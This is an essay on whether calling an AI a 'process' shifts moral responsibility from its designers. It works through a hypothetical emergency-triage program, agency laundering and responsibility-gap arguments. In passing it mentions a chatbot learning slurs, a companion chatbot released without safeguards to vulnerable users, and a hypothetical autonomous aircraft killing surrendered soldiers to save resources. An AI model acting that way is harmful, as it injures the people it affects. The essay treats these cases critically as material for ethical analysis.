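# Does describing an AI as a mere process shift moral responsibility away from its designers?

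## What it means to call an AI a process, and what responsibility means

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often describe them as procedures, saying that the model optimizes an objective, the algorithm ranks the applicants, or the system outputs a score. Such a *process description* suggests that the system merely runs, with no one choosing its particular results. If no one chose a result, it can seem that no one has to answer for it, but philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether that follows. An *agent description* instead presents the system as deciding and acting on its own, which can also draw attention away from the people who built it. People often confuse two questions in this debate. One is whether the description changes who is responsible when a system harms someone. The other is whether it changes whom people blame, sue or punish.

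### A death in an emergency department

In a hypothetical case, a software company sells hospitals a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Its engineers chose to have it predict whether a patient will need intensive care within 24 hours. They trained it on the records of 200,000 earlier visits, and the training determined how much each symptom counts. They also set an alert threshold of 5 percent. The screen turns red when the predicted risk is at or above the threshold and shows "low risk" otherwise.

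One hospital bought the program and then cut the night shift at its intake desk from two nurses to one. A man of 58 came in with stomach pain and a slight fever. The program gave him a 4 percent chance of needing intensive care, and the screen showed "low risk". The nurse could have overruled the rating, but she had forty people waiting, so she accepted it. Five hours later the man died of sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection. He would have lived if a doctor had examined him in the first hour.

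A system's *specification* is everything its builders fix that determines what it does: its goal, data, thresholds, rules, defaults and permissions. A *designer* is a person or company that fixes part of the specification, here the software company and its engineers. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use and decides where it runs and what access it has. The nurse is the *operator*, the person who runs or supervises the system at the time of the harm. She is also a *user*, someone who relies on the system's output for their own purpose, like a student who asks a chatbot for help with homework. The roles can overlap. If the hospital had changed the threshold itself, it would also have become the designer of that threshold.

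Engineers still decide a good deal about a program that learns, though "specification" may sound too strong a word for what they do. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, call such systems "under-specified", because machine learning lets them reach a goal without explicit instructions for doing so. No engineer wrote a rule about men of 58 with slight fevers. But Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, show what designers do decide with the example of a program that buys shares in the best company on the market and sometimes finds two companies tied. Its designers can make it ask the user, choose the one whose name comes first alphabetically, choose the older firm or pick at random. If it picks at random, the designers cannot predict the purchase, but they chose to leave it to chance and decided what the program could buy.

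Johnson and Verdicchio add the case of a Microsoft chatbot that learned racial slurs from Twitter users. Its posts were unpredictable, but it never learned to do anything except post. Such a limit is less reassuring in newer systems. Porter and colleagues describe language models that pursue complex goals over long periods once someone gives them access to tools and services. In these systems, the permissions are a large part of the specification.

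### Three descriptions of the same event

| Description | Account of the death | Whom a listener notices |
|---|---|---|
| Process | "The score came to 4 percent, below the alert threshold, and the patient joined the general queue." | No one |
| Tool | "The nurse used a risk calculator and relied on its reading." | The nurse |
| Agent | "The AI judged the patient low risk and sent him to wait." | The program |

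The process and tool accounts are factually accurate, and the only word used loosely in the agent account is "judged". The accounts differ in which facts they include. One could just as truthfully report that the company set the alert at 5 percent, the hospital left one nurse on duty and the nurse accepted the rating.

Johnson and Verdicchio call this omission "sociotechnical blindness", a failure to see the people and decisions that make an AI system what it is. They were mainly concerned with talk of "autonomous" machines. Engineers, they explain, call a program autonomous when it settles its course of action while running, without human intervention, but many listeners take the word to mean something closer to free will. Describing an AI as a process leaves out the same people, even when nobody mentions autonomy. Johnson and Verdicchio propose reserving the term "AI system" for the program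 together with the people and institutions around it, so that any description of the hospital's system would have to include its staffing.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) criticizes commentators who call generative AI "a tool" and say that the harm depends on the user. It describes an AI agent as an actor in society, with abilities such as planning and reasoning. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, contest the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual system. Neither position settles who is responsible for the death. A program that can plan its steps might still be unable to owe anyone an explanation.

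### Kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and arguments about AI often shift from one to another. Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reprints a story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that illustrates them. A ship's captain is responsible for his passengers' safety, meaning he has a duty to keep them safe. He gets drunk every night and is responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning he caused it. Doctors consider him responsible for his actions because he is sane, and courts find him legally responsible for the deaths. The captain maintains that the winter storms were responsible, which describes the shipwreck as a process. The storms may have helped sink the ship, but that would not change his duty or his guilt.

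*Causal responsibility* is the easiest kind to establish, because an actor needs only to have been a cause. Porter and colleagues suggest that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Here, the infection, the score, the threshold, the words on the screen, the lone nurse and her acceptance together guaranteed the man's death. With a threshold of 3 percent, the screen would have turned red, a doctor would have come and the man would have lived, so the threshold was a cause. The nurse's acceptance and the program's score pass the same test. But causing something does not by itself make anyone guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the case of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect.

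*Blameworthiness* requires more. On Johnson's account, a person is typically to blame when they could understand and control their behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do, and caused harm as a result. An engineer at the software company would fit this description if she had skipped a routine check on how "low risk" patients were doing and the check would have exposed the danger.

*Answerability* means owing an explanation, and a person can owe one without being to blame. *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (Gardner, 2008) treats the ability to explain oneself as the basic form of responsibility. A reasoning being can justify an action by giving good reasons for it, or excuse it by giving good reasons for the fear or confusion that led to it. The company might justify its threshold by arguing that a lower one would set off so many alerts that nurses would stop reading them.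 If that is right, the company has given the explanation it owed and may deserve no blame.

Gardner contrasts such answers with explanations that treat a person as an object. Someone knocked onto a bystander by a blow has no reasons to give for falling, though he may have to explain why he did not shout a warning. A process description also explains by causes. That is appropriate for the program, but not when a family asks the company why it chose 5 percent, because the engineers had reasons and can state them.

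The *duty to prevent harm* is forward-looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) retells a case from the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn. A programmer wrote code to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole but never considered that a patient might be underneath. A technician later lowered the device to table height and crushed a patient. Gotterbarn holds that programmers have a moral duty to think about such possibilities, whether or not the law requires it. But Porter and colleagues argue that a role should demand only what a person can practically achieve, which counts against expecting one nurse to recheck forty ratings.

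*Legal liability* is a duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and it can exist without moral blame. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a claimant alleging negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. Under other rules, the claimant has less to prove. Strict product liability can make a company pay for a defect even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. Under vicarious liability, an employer is legally responsible for an employee's wrong, so the hospital might owe the man's family money for the nurse's negligence. The program cannot owe them anything because, as Porter and colleagues note, no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons.

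### The control and knowledge conditions

Philosophers usually make moral responsibility depend on two conditions. The *control condition* requires that a person could have affected what happened. The *knowledge condition* requires that they knew, or should have known, what might happen. Most of the dispute about process descriptions is over whether designers meet these conditions.

In the hospital, several parties shared control. The company controlled the threshold and the hospital controlled the night shift, but neither had a say in the other's decisions. The nurse could overrule the rating but had almost no time to do so. Automation tends to spread control in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing reports research on public administration in which discretion over loans, benefits and fines moved from the officials who meet citizens to the managers and computer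 experts who turn policy into code. When a clerk can no longer make exceptions to a rule, control over the case in front of her passes to whoever wrote the rule into the software, along with control over thousands of other cases.

Designers can be responsible for a harm even though they act long before it happens. Under Carolina Sartorio's principle of derivative responsibility, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry, a person who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided the knowledge condition holds. Andrew Khoury disagrees, arguing that people are blameworthy only for what they will, never for the outcomes. On his view, designers, deployers and nurses would not be to blame for the death itself, but their choices could still be criticized.

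The knowledge required for responsibility is harder to specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes John, who presses a button he thinks is a light switch, but it starts a treadmill and breaks Mary's arm. His ignorance excuses him unless he is to blame for it, for instance because he ignored a warning sign above the button. Philosophers disagree about how much John must foresee to be responsible. Some say he must believe that pressing the button could cause exactly the kind of event that occurred, while others require only a belief that someone might be harmed.

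The engineers knew nothing of the man with the fever. But if the program's estimates are accurate, about four of every hundred patients who score 4 percent will need intensive care, and the screen will show "low risk" for all hundred. The engineers could know that some patients would deteriorate under that label without knowing which. So although no one chose the man's own rating, the engineers did choose the rule that labelled his score "low risk". They were not necessarily wrong to choose it, since any threshold above zero will miss someone.

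A stricter view, first defended by Michael Zimmerman, is that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from something the person did while fully aware that it was wrong. On that view, a company that never thought to study its "low risk" patients may have an excuse, but a company that knowingly cancelled the study does not. The more common standard, reasonable foreseeability, judges a company by what a careful company would have found out. The nurse has a better claim to ignorance than the company because her screen showed a label without the number.

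### Being responsible and holding responsible

Judging that someone *is* responsible means judging that they stand in the right relation to what happened, while *holding* them responsible means responding to them with resentment, a demand for an apology, a lawsuit or a prison sentence. According to Porter and colleagues, people can rightly hold a person morally responsible only if that person is responsible. But people can get this wrong, as when a hospital dismisses a nurse who did all that anyone could have done, or a company that never tested a threshold escapes notice.

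Some philosophers doubt that responsibility can be sharply separated from how people assign it. P. F. Strawson grounded responsibility in people's emotional responses to one another's good or ill will, and on one reading, he held that there are no facts about who is responsible apart from those responses. If so, a description that changed everyone's reactions might also change who is responsible. R. Jay Wallace also ties these facts to human practice, but he gives a reason to resist that conclusion. The practice has its own standard of fairness, and a community can violate it by blaming the wrong person. Blaming the nurse because a press release never mentioned the threshold would be unfair by that standard, no matter how many people shared the reaction.

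Surveys can measure whom people hold responsible, but even a majority answer can't show who is responsible. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) had participants rank three candidates from most to least responsible: the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system itself. In one scenario, a student relies on an AI system's answer to a homework problem and gets it wrong. In another, someone uses AI to run a misinformation campaign. The ranking format would put the software company and the hospital in a single category, and it doesn't allow the answer "no one".

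### Where responsibility might go

Saying that responsibility "shifts" implies that there is a fixed amount of it, so one party has less when another has more. Liability sometimes works like that, because once a court has found someone to pay, the others may owe nothing. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum contrasts liability with accountability, which applies to everyone connected to the outcome, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing. Even if the nurse was at fault, that need not reduce the company's fault.

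If responsibility does shift away from the designers, it would most readily fall on the operator. Porter and colleagues describe clinicians as potential "liability sinks", who absorb the legal cost of a faulty recommendation because they are often the easiest people to sue. The moral counterpart is the *moral crumple zone*, an operator who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. Describing an AI as a tool similarly tends to shift blame onto users, including those who had no part in supervising the system.

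Responsibility might also pass to the machine. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation warning that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed treating artificial agents as accountable but not responsible, and modifying or deleting those that behave badly. Deleting the hospital's program might protect the next patient, but it would not explain to the man's family why the alert stood at 5 percent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that holding an AI itself accountable can be useful, particularly when no one can find an owner. Porter and colleagues reject any transfer of moral responsibility to machines because an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. They add that companies could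 use talk of such a transfer to diminish their own responsibility.

The remaining possibility is that no one is responsible. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, where a machine causes harm but no person meets the conditions for being responsible for it. In the hospital case, this would happen only if the company, the hospital and the nurse each lacked either the necessary control or the necessary knowledge.

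## The view that designers stay responsible however the system is described

Several philosophers and computer ethicists would hold the company in the hospital case to account for its 5 percent threshold whether it called the program a procedure, a tool or an intelligent assistant. Their argument has five steps:

1. What an AI system does depends on its specification and training, together with the inputs it receives and the setting it runs in.
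2. People fixed the specification, arranged the training and decided to put the system to use.
3. Describing the system as a mere process adds nothing to the causes of a harm and removes nothing from them.
4. Whether people are responsible for a harm depends on what they did, what they could control, and what they knew or should have known.
5. Anyone who was responsible for the harm therefore remains responsible, whatever the description.

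The argument shows only that a company that deserves blame can't escape it by describing the program in a particular way. A company that chose its threshold carefully may deserve no blame under any description.

Step 4 would fail if people's reactions were what made someone responsible, as one reading of Strawson holds. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, instead agree with the philosopher Marina Oshana, who holds that people are fitting targets of resentment because they are responsible. Step 2 needs more support, since designers often do their work years before a harm occurs, and a program that learns may have changed in the meantime.

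### Moral entities but not moral agents

Deborah Johnson's *Computer systems* (2006) supports this view, starting from a standard philosophical account of action, on which a person acts when beliefs, desires and an intention to act cause them to do something. Computers come close to meeting this account. Their internal states cause behaviour, which can hurt people, but they form no intention to act. Johnson imagines John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. John shoots her, while Jack does nothing. They differ because John formed an intention to act, which Johnson traces to John's freedom.

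She concludes that computers can never be moral agents on their own. For programs whose behaviour is partly random, her argument supports only a weaker conclusion, because she concedes that we can't know whether their kind of freedom resembles ours. Her case for holding designers responsible doesn't depend on the answer, since someone who releases a free agent may also bear some responsibility.

Johnson thinks it is a mistake to class a program with storms and falling rocks, as a process description does. Unlike a rock, which could not have been otherwise, an artifact responds to its inputs as it does because someone designed it that way. She calls this built-in readiness to respond in a particular way the artifact's "intentionality". This intentionality makes a computer system a *moral entity*, something that belongs in a moral assessment even though it makes no sense to blame it.

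Her example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Nobody is operating the mine when the child steps on it, and it explodes by mechanical necessity. Neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it explodes under anything heavy enough. A report that pressure set off the charge would be accurate but would omit those intentions.

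Johnson then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns which methods work best. In time, neither the designer nor the user knows exactly how the program gets in. She thinks the learning changes nothing, because "it learns as it was programmed to learn".

In both cases Johnson finds a designer, an artifact and a user acting together, and she would assess all of them. For the man with sepsis, that would include the hospital and the nurse as well as the company. She establishes that designers are part of what happens, but not how much blame each party deserves. The maker of a kitchen knife is connected in the same way to a stabbing, yet few people would blame them. Whether designers are at fault still depends on control and knowledge.

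*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* objects that people cannot treat an autonomous AI system as an instrument when it may have no human operator. But a landmine is an instrument, and it has no operator either. It is harder to hold someone responsible for an AI agent whose owner no one can find, but someone may still be responsible.

### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that can keep people from having to answer for harm done by computer systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated her list for machine learning.

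One barrier, which she called *many hands*, is that so many people build a system that it is hard to say whose decision caused a failure. One team may define the task and gather the data, another choose the type of model, another train many versions and keep the best, and another monitor it in use. They often start from a general-purpose model that a different company trained. If the hospital's program overlooked sepsis because the old records were poor, the fault could lie with whoever chose the records, whoever tested the program or whoever sold it to that hospital. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

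*Bugs* become a barrier when developers present errors as natural hazards of programming that are no one's fault. The errors considered unavoidable change over time. Once good debugging tools exist, a programmer who doesn't use them looks negligent. But machine learning has also made some errors easier to excuse, because developers can plausibly present wrong classifications as part of how the method works. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, quotes the remark that AI development is "not that straightforward because these are all probabilistic systems".

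Nissenbaum compares blaming the computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helped cause the harm but intended nothing. Cooper and colleagues show how a guarantee of accuracy can also deflect blame from people. Suppose engineers promise that a program will be 94 percent accurate at detecting tumours, and it is. When the program misses a patient's tumour, they can reply that it is performing as expected, as if nobody had decided to accept that error rate. If the patient rejects that answer, they can call her case a bug. If she then points out that the program is making no more errors than they promised, they can go back to the guarantee.

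The remaining barrier is *ownership without liability*. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use their terms of service to disclaim liability for what the products do. Some also refuse independent audits, citing trade secrecy. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for those best placed to prevent harm, so that victims no longer have to bear harms that others dismiss as bad luck.

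Process descriptions make it easier to blame bugs or the computer. They have less to do with two other barriers to accountability, many hands and ownership without liability, which come from the way companies organise work and write contracts. Those barriers would remain even if everyone described the system accurately.

### Selling a system that no one can check

In *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms*, Kirsten Martin (2018) argues that a firm that develops an algorithm also decides how large a part people can play in the resulting decisions. If the firm designs the algorithm so that people can't take responsibility, she argues, it should be accountable for the ethical consequences of the algorithm's use. Her conclusion contradicts a defense that a company might offer, that its system is too opaque for anyone to answer for what it does.

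In the hospital case, the nurse saw only a label, so she couldn't tell that the man was one point below the threshold. The company could have displayed his score and the symptoms behind it, and given her a way to report ratings that proved wrong. By leaving these out, it kept the job of finding and correcting mistakes. Any one mistake may be an accident, but the company chose a design that made mistakes hard for the ward to catch.

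Martin's argument is most persuasive when a firm keeps its system secret. But some models are hard to interpret even for the people who trained them, and their makers might object that they hid nothing. Joshua Kroll's *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018) rejects that defence, arguing that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. Even if Kroll is wrong, the firm still chose to sell a system for urgent medical decisions that neither it nor the buyer could check. The hospital also bears some responsibility because it chose to buy the system.

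### Agency laundering

Rubel and colleagues identify a further wrong, *agency laundering*, in which people obscure their own responsibility for an action by having a technology or process take it. This keeps others from demanding an explanation. The term is an analogy to money laundering, in which someone mixes illegal cash with the income of an honest business.

In their introductory example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so. To avoid her colleagues' anger, she gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows want the subject gone. When colleagues complain, she tells them the committee made the decision.

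Travis Kalanick, then chief executive of Uber, gave a similar answer about surge pricing, the higher fares Uber charges when demand exceeds the supply of drivers. "We are not setting the price," he said. "The market is setting the price." Uber's app predicts when fares will surge and prompts drivers to work at those times. Rubel and colleagues find that both cases meet all five conditions of their definition.

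| Condition | The department chair | Uber's surge prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is morally responsible for a domain. | She is in charge of the curriculum. | Uber is responsible for how it gets drivers onto the road. |
| They ensure that another person, process or thing helps to cause what happens there. | She has a committee decide. | Uber has an algorithm predict surges and prompt drivers. |
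| They credit it with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability. | She implies that the committee will weigh the evidence fairly. | Uber implies that the prediction is a neutral reading of demand. |
| This obscures how much they themselves contributed. | Colleagues can't see that she arranged the result. | Drivers see a fact about the market, although Uber defines what a surge is and uses it to attract them. |
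| As a result, they fail to account adequately for what happened. | She explains the committee's role and conceals her own reasons. | Uber points to the market when an expected surge disappears. |

Uber helps make surges disappear. Its prompts might bring so many drivers to Times Square on New Year's Eve that supply catches up with demand, and a driver who came for the higher fare gets an ordinary one. Kalanick's statement was partly true, since fares did respond to supply and demand. But Uber designed the system that turned demand into fares, and it sent the message that brought the driver there.

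Rubel and colleagues don't count every use of an algorithm to influence people as laundering. Uber also reminds drivers when they are close to an earnings goal, which some critics call manipulative. The company has said openly that it does this to encourage driving, so its role is clear. Sincere delegation isn't laundering either. A chair who sends the same decision to a committee because she believes in departmental democracy has to explain only why she delegated it, even if she can predict the vote.

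On this account, a misleading description of a system as a mere process does not shift the original responsibility, and it makes the speaker responsible for misleading people as well. This can be true even if the company's threshold was sensible, because the dead man's family was still entitled to hear the reasons for it.

Laundering requires a responsible party, whereas a responsibility gap is a harm for which no one is responsible. Andreas Matthias, who coined the latter term in 2004, gave the example of a toy that injures a child while learning its way around a new home. He was concerned with the toy's movements, which no one controlled. Rubel and colleagues imagine that the manufacturer sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. If the manufacturer then claimed that machine learning is opaque and that it couldn't have anticipated the injury, it would be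 using the idea of a responsibility gap to launder its agency. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether real gaps exist. Even if no one could have predicted the toy's movements, the manufacturer would have to explain why it didn't test the toy fully.

People can also launder responsibility without meaning to. Johnston (2023), in *The Algorithm Decides*, considers organisations that describe an algorithm in human terms to make it easier to understand. Suppose a bank clerk tells a rejected applicant that "the algorithm decides". The clerk may only be trying to help, but the applicant may never ask who set the lending rules or who could reverse the decision. Johnston argues that explanations can close responsibility gaps, provided they don't attribute the decision to the algorithm. The clerk's phrase describes the algorithm as an agent, but a process description such as "your score fell below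 the cut-off" could discourage an appeal just as easily. A well-meaning clerk is hardly to blame in the way the scheming chair is, but the bank has less of an excuse if it wrote the clerk's script.

### Harms that designers did not foresee

One objection to this view is that it blames designers for what they could not predict, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* raises about the developers of AI agents. Johnson replies that people who build or use a system they don't fully understand are "engaging in risky behavior" and should be careful about what they release. But she accepts that people are not responsible for consequences they could not foresee, so her reply works only where the risk was foreseeable. The designer of a worm program, for example, doesn't know how it will enter a given computer but knows that it will enter computers. Someone with no reason to expect any harm would have a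 much better excuse.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) extends this reply to systems with random outputs. A company that builds a chatbot doesn't choose each reply, but its design choices shape the range of replies and how often bad ones occur. The paper holds the company culpable for those choices, to a degree that depends on what it knew or should have known about rare, serious outcomes. In one example, a chatbot's makers designed it for intimate conversation, had it maintain a persona, omitted safeguards and offered it to vulnerable users. They may not have intended any particular harmful message, but such messages were a foreseeable risk. The paper compares this to how the law assigns responsibility when a child or a domesticated animal causes harm.

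In 2017, the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook advertisers could target users in a category called "Jew hater", which an algorithm had created from what people typed into their profiles. Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, said the company "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". Rubel and colleagues accept that this was true, but they hold that Facebook's responsibility depends on what it could reasonably have found out. They note that it had saved labour costs by not having people check the categories.

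How far such replies apply depends on how broadly one describes the harm. Designers would nearly always have an excuse if they had to foresee the exact event, but never if foreseeing any harm at all were enough, since almost any software company can foresee that its product might hurt somebody. The hospital's software company could foresee that some patients with a "low risk" label would deteriorate, which was specific enough for it to know what to check. But a company that gives an AI agent access to thousands of tools may be able to list many kinds of harm without knowing which ones call for a safeguard.

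### Descriptions that operators rely on

Another objection is to step 3, the claim that a description adds nothing to the causes of a harm. That is true of a press statement a company issues after a death, but it may be false of a brochure a nurse read before her shift. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) warns that users may come to treat AI systems as collaborators whose "judgments" they can defer to. If the company had advertised its program as a tireless clinical colleague, and the nurse had trusted it more as a result, the advertisement would be one cause of the man's death.

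Descriptions of AI can also influence what organisations buy. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, discuss "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility dissipates between officials and machines. If officials believe that AI is necessarily opaque, they may make it so by buying a system that keeps too few records for anyone to find out why it refused a claim. Schmitz and Bryson trace ethics sinks to design decisions, both in the technology and in the institution that adopts it, and consider an institution negligent if it allows them. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) predicts that the more independent agency people attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does.

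Defenders of the view can accept all this by restricting step 3 to descriptions given after the harm. Describing a system before the harm is an act, like setting a threshold, and the person who does it can be responsible for its effects. A company that oversells its program would then bear more responsibility.

By the same reasoning, an honest description given in advance can reduce a designer's responsibility. Northpointe, which developed a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, made clear that it had not designed the program for sentencing. Rubel and colleagues recount that a Wisconsin judge still referred to the program's report when sentencing Eric Loomis. A judge who knows of such a warning takes on more of the responsibility for relying on the score. The hospital's software company could have told buyers that some "low risk" patients will need intensive care, so a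 nurse should examine everyone with that label. But a warning helps only if people can act on it. If the company knew that the hospital had one nurse on duty at night, it had reason to doubt that she could examine all of those patients.

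## The view that learning systems cause harm for which no one is fully responsible

The hospital's program stopped learning before it went on sale, and people set its alert threshold. Suppose the company also sells a version that keeps learning on the ward. Nurses on the night shift often close a red alert without calling a doctor, and the program counts each closed alert as a false alarm. Over six months it raises its threshold from 5 percent to 8 percent. A woman then arrives with a predicted risk of 6 percent, the screen shows "low risk", and she dies of an infection that a doctor would have caught. No engineer or manager chose or approved the 8 percent threshold, and the nurses did not know that closing an alert affected later patients.

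Some philosophers think cases like this can leave no one fully responsible for a death. If they are right, a spokesperson who says that "the threshold rose during operation" is describing what happened accurately rather than making an excuse. The gap in responsibility comes from how the system works, so it would exist even if the company had called the program a digital doctor. The company would be guilty of agency laundering only if it were hiding a part it had actually played in the death.

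### How designers lose control

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the control condition, which he takes to include knowledge. He thinks this explains how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The operator learns from the manual what a machine will do, which gives her control over it, so she is responsible for the results as long as it works as described. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

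Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible for the accident and that society bears the cost.

He then supposes that the vehicle can learn. It films the ground it crosses, records how hard each crossing was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If it falls into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle was relying on data it had gathered after landing.

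Matthias argues that this loss of control grows with each advance in programming. The author of a conventional program writes every instruction and can inspect and correct all of them, so she is responsible for every error. A neural network stores what it has learned across many numerical weights, and its maker can find out what it will do only by testing it. With reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error and may keep learning after release. Matthias's example is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which costs the firm a great deal of money. The manufacturer can't remove such errors in advance, because the system learns by making them.

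Human supervision won't always help. Some machines work too fast for anyone to follow, and others are used where no expert is available, as when a program diagnoses lung cancer in a rural area without a pathologist. Matthias also thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic, since simpler ones can't do the same work. That leaves society with a growing class of harms for which it would be unjust to blame anyone.

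He wanted moral practice and the law to deal with the gap. Nearly twenty years later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

The argument doesn't show that designers who can't predict what a machine will do on a given day know too little to be responsible. Matthias considers the reply that a manufacturer might know, for example, that 97 percent of its elevators run within 1 percent of their best performance, but he dismisses it because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. Yet designers who know an error rate can be responsible for accepting it, even if, like the engineers who set the 5 percent threshold, they can't say which patients it will affect. Matthias's argument is stronger for the learning version of the triage program, because its error rate changes after the company has stopped measuring it.

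### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The bombing is not a targeting error; the system may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, partly because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why.

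The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and a truly autonomous weapon can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who sent the aircraft didn't choose its targets. Sparrow thinks the machine itself could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. A machine like that would be a person, so sending it into battle would again risk soldiers' lives, which is what the army built robots to avoid. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues instead that future military robots could be blameworthy even if they couldn't feel pain.

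Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions that their commanders don't fully control but are too young to be blamed for them. He concludes that armies shouldn't use the weapons. Keeping a human in charge of each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop that safeguard as combat becomes too fast for humans to react.

Matthias's argument requires only a machine that adapts, and such a machine is well described as a process. Sparrow's weapon acts on something like its own beliefs and aims, so it would be accurately described as an agent. He accepts that the weapons of 2007 were not like this and that officers could be held responsible for them as they are for artillery. His argument applies only to machines that are really autonomous, so it does not support a company that calls an ordinary program autonomous.

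### The wish to punish someone

Compensating the victims of robots is easier than finding someone to punish. Danaher points out in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that strict liability or a public insurance fund could compensate victims even when no one was at fault. But people want punishment to fall on someone who deserves it. Danaher cites experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's norms even when doing so left them worse off, and others in which they matched the punishment to how blameworthy the offender was.

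Danaher expects that as robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to blame. The robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires. Their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless, and any remaining blame may be spread thinly across a large team. Danaher calls the result a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone but no one deserves to be punished.

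He admits that a strict believer in deserved punishment might see no gap here, since no guilty person goes free. But he worries that an unsatisfied public will find a scapegoat. He also warns against letting people vent their anger on the robot. If looking human makes a robot easier to blame, a manufacturer has a reason to make its robots look human and so escape blame it may deserve.

### Four gaps instead of one

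Matthias, Sparrow and Danaher focus mostly on blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI can also weaken other forms of responsibility. The learning triage program could produce all four gaps they describe.

| Gap | What is missing | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | No one chose 8 percent, and perhaps no one could have predicted it. |
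| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | The nurse can't tell the family why the screen showed "low risk". |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A public hospital can't explain its own triage rule, because a private company's software sets it. |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | The engineers work on accuracy, and nobody thinks it is their job to watch the threshold. |

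On their account, learning is only one source of these gaps. Bureaucracies and corporations already had the problem of many hands, which AI makes worse by adding participants and making their decisions harder to explain. This weakens the claim that the gap comes from the nature of the system. A record of every change to the threshold would have let the nurse explain the rating, and a named engineer could have reviewed that record each week. The company arranged neither, so even if it is accurate to say that nobody knew why the threshold moved, people could have prevented that ignorance.

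Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject both the "fatalist" response, which they attribute to Matthias and Sparrow, and the "deflationist" response that nothing is new. They also doubt that clearer algorithms or stricter liability laws would be enough on their own. They want designers to shape the whole system of people, institutions and machines so that it responds to human reasons and fits what people can do, an approach called *meaningful human control*.

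### Tracing blame to the decision to release

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we blame him because he could have decided not to drive. Philosophers call this *tracing*. Similarly, even if nobody controlled the threshold when it reached 8 percent, someone decided to sell a program that could change it. Schieman, writing about autonomous weapons, grants that there is "an obvious sense" in which people who release lethal robots are responsible for what the robots do. Even Matthias allows, in a note, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without properly advertising its dangers, though he calls this "a different point".

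Sparrow considers a version of this reply for officers. An officer who fires artillery knows that some shells will land off target and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow objects that treating a weapon that selects its own targets as just an inaccurate shell ignores the autonomy for which the army bought it. But his comparison with child soldiers counts against this objection. Sending a child into battle is a grave wrong in itself, and few people would excuse the commander because he couldn't control whom the child shot. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion and argues that the military chain of command offers a way to settle who is responsible.

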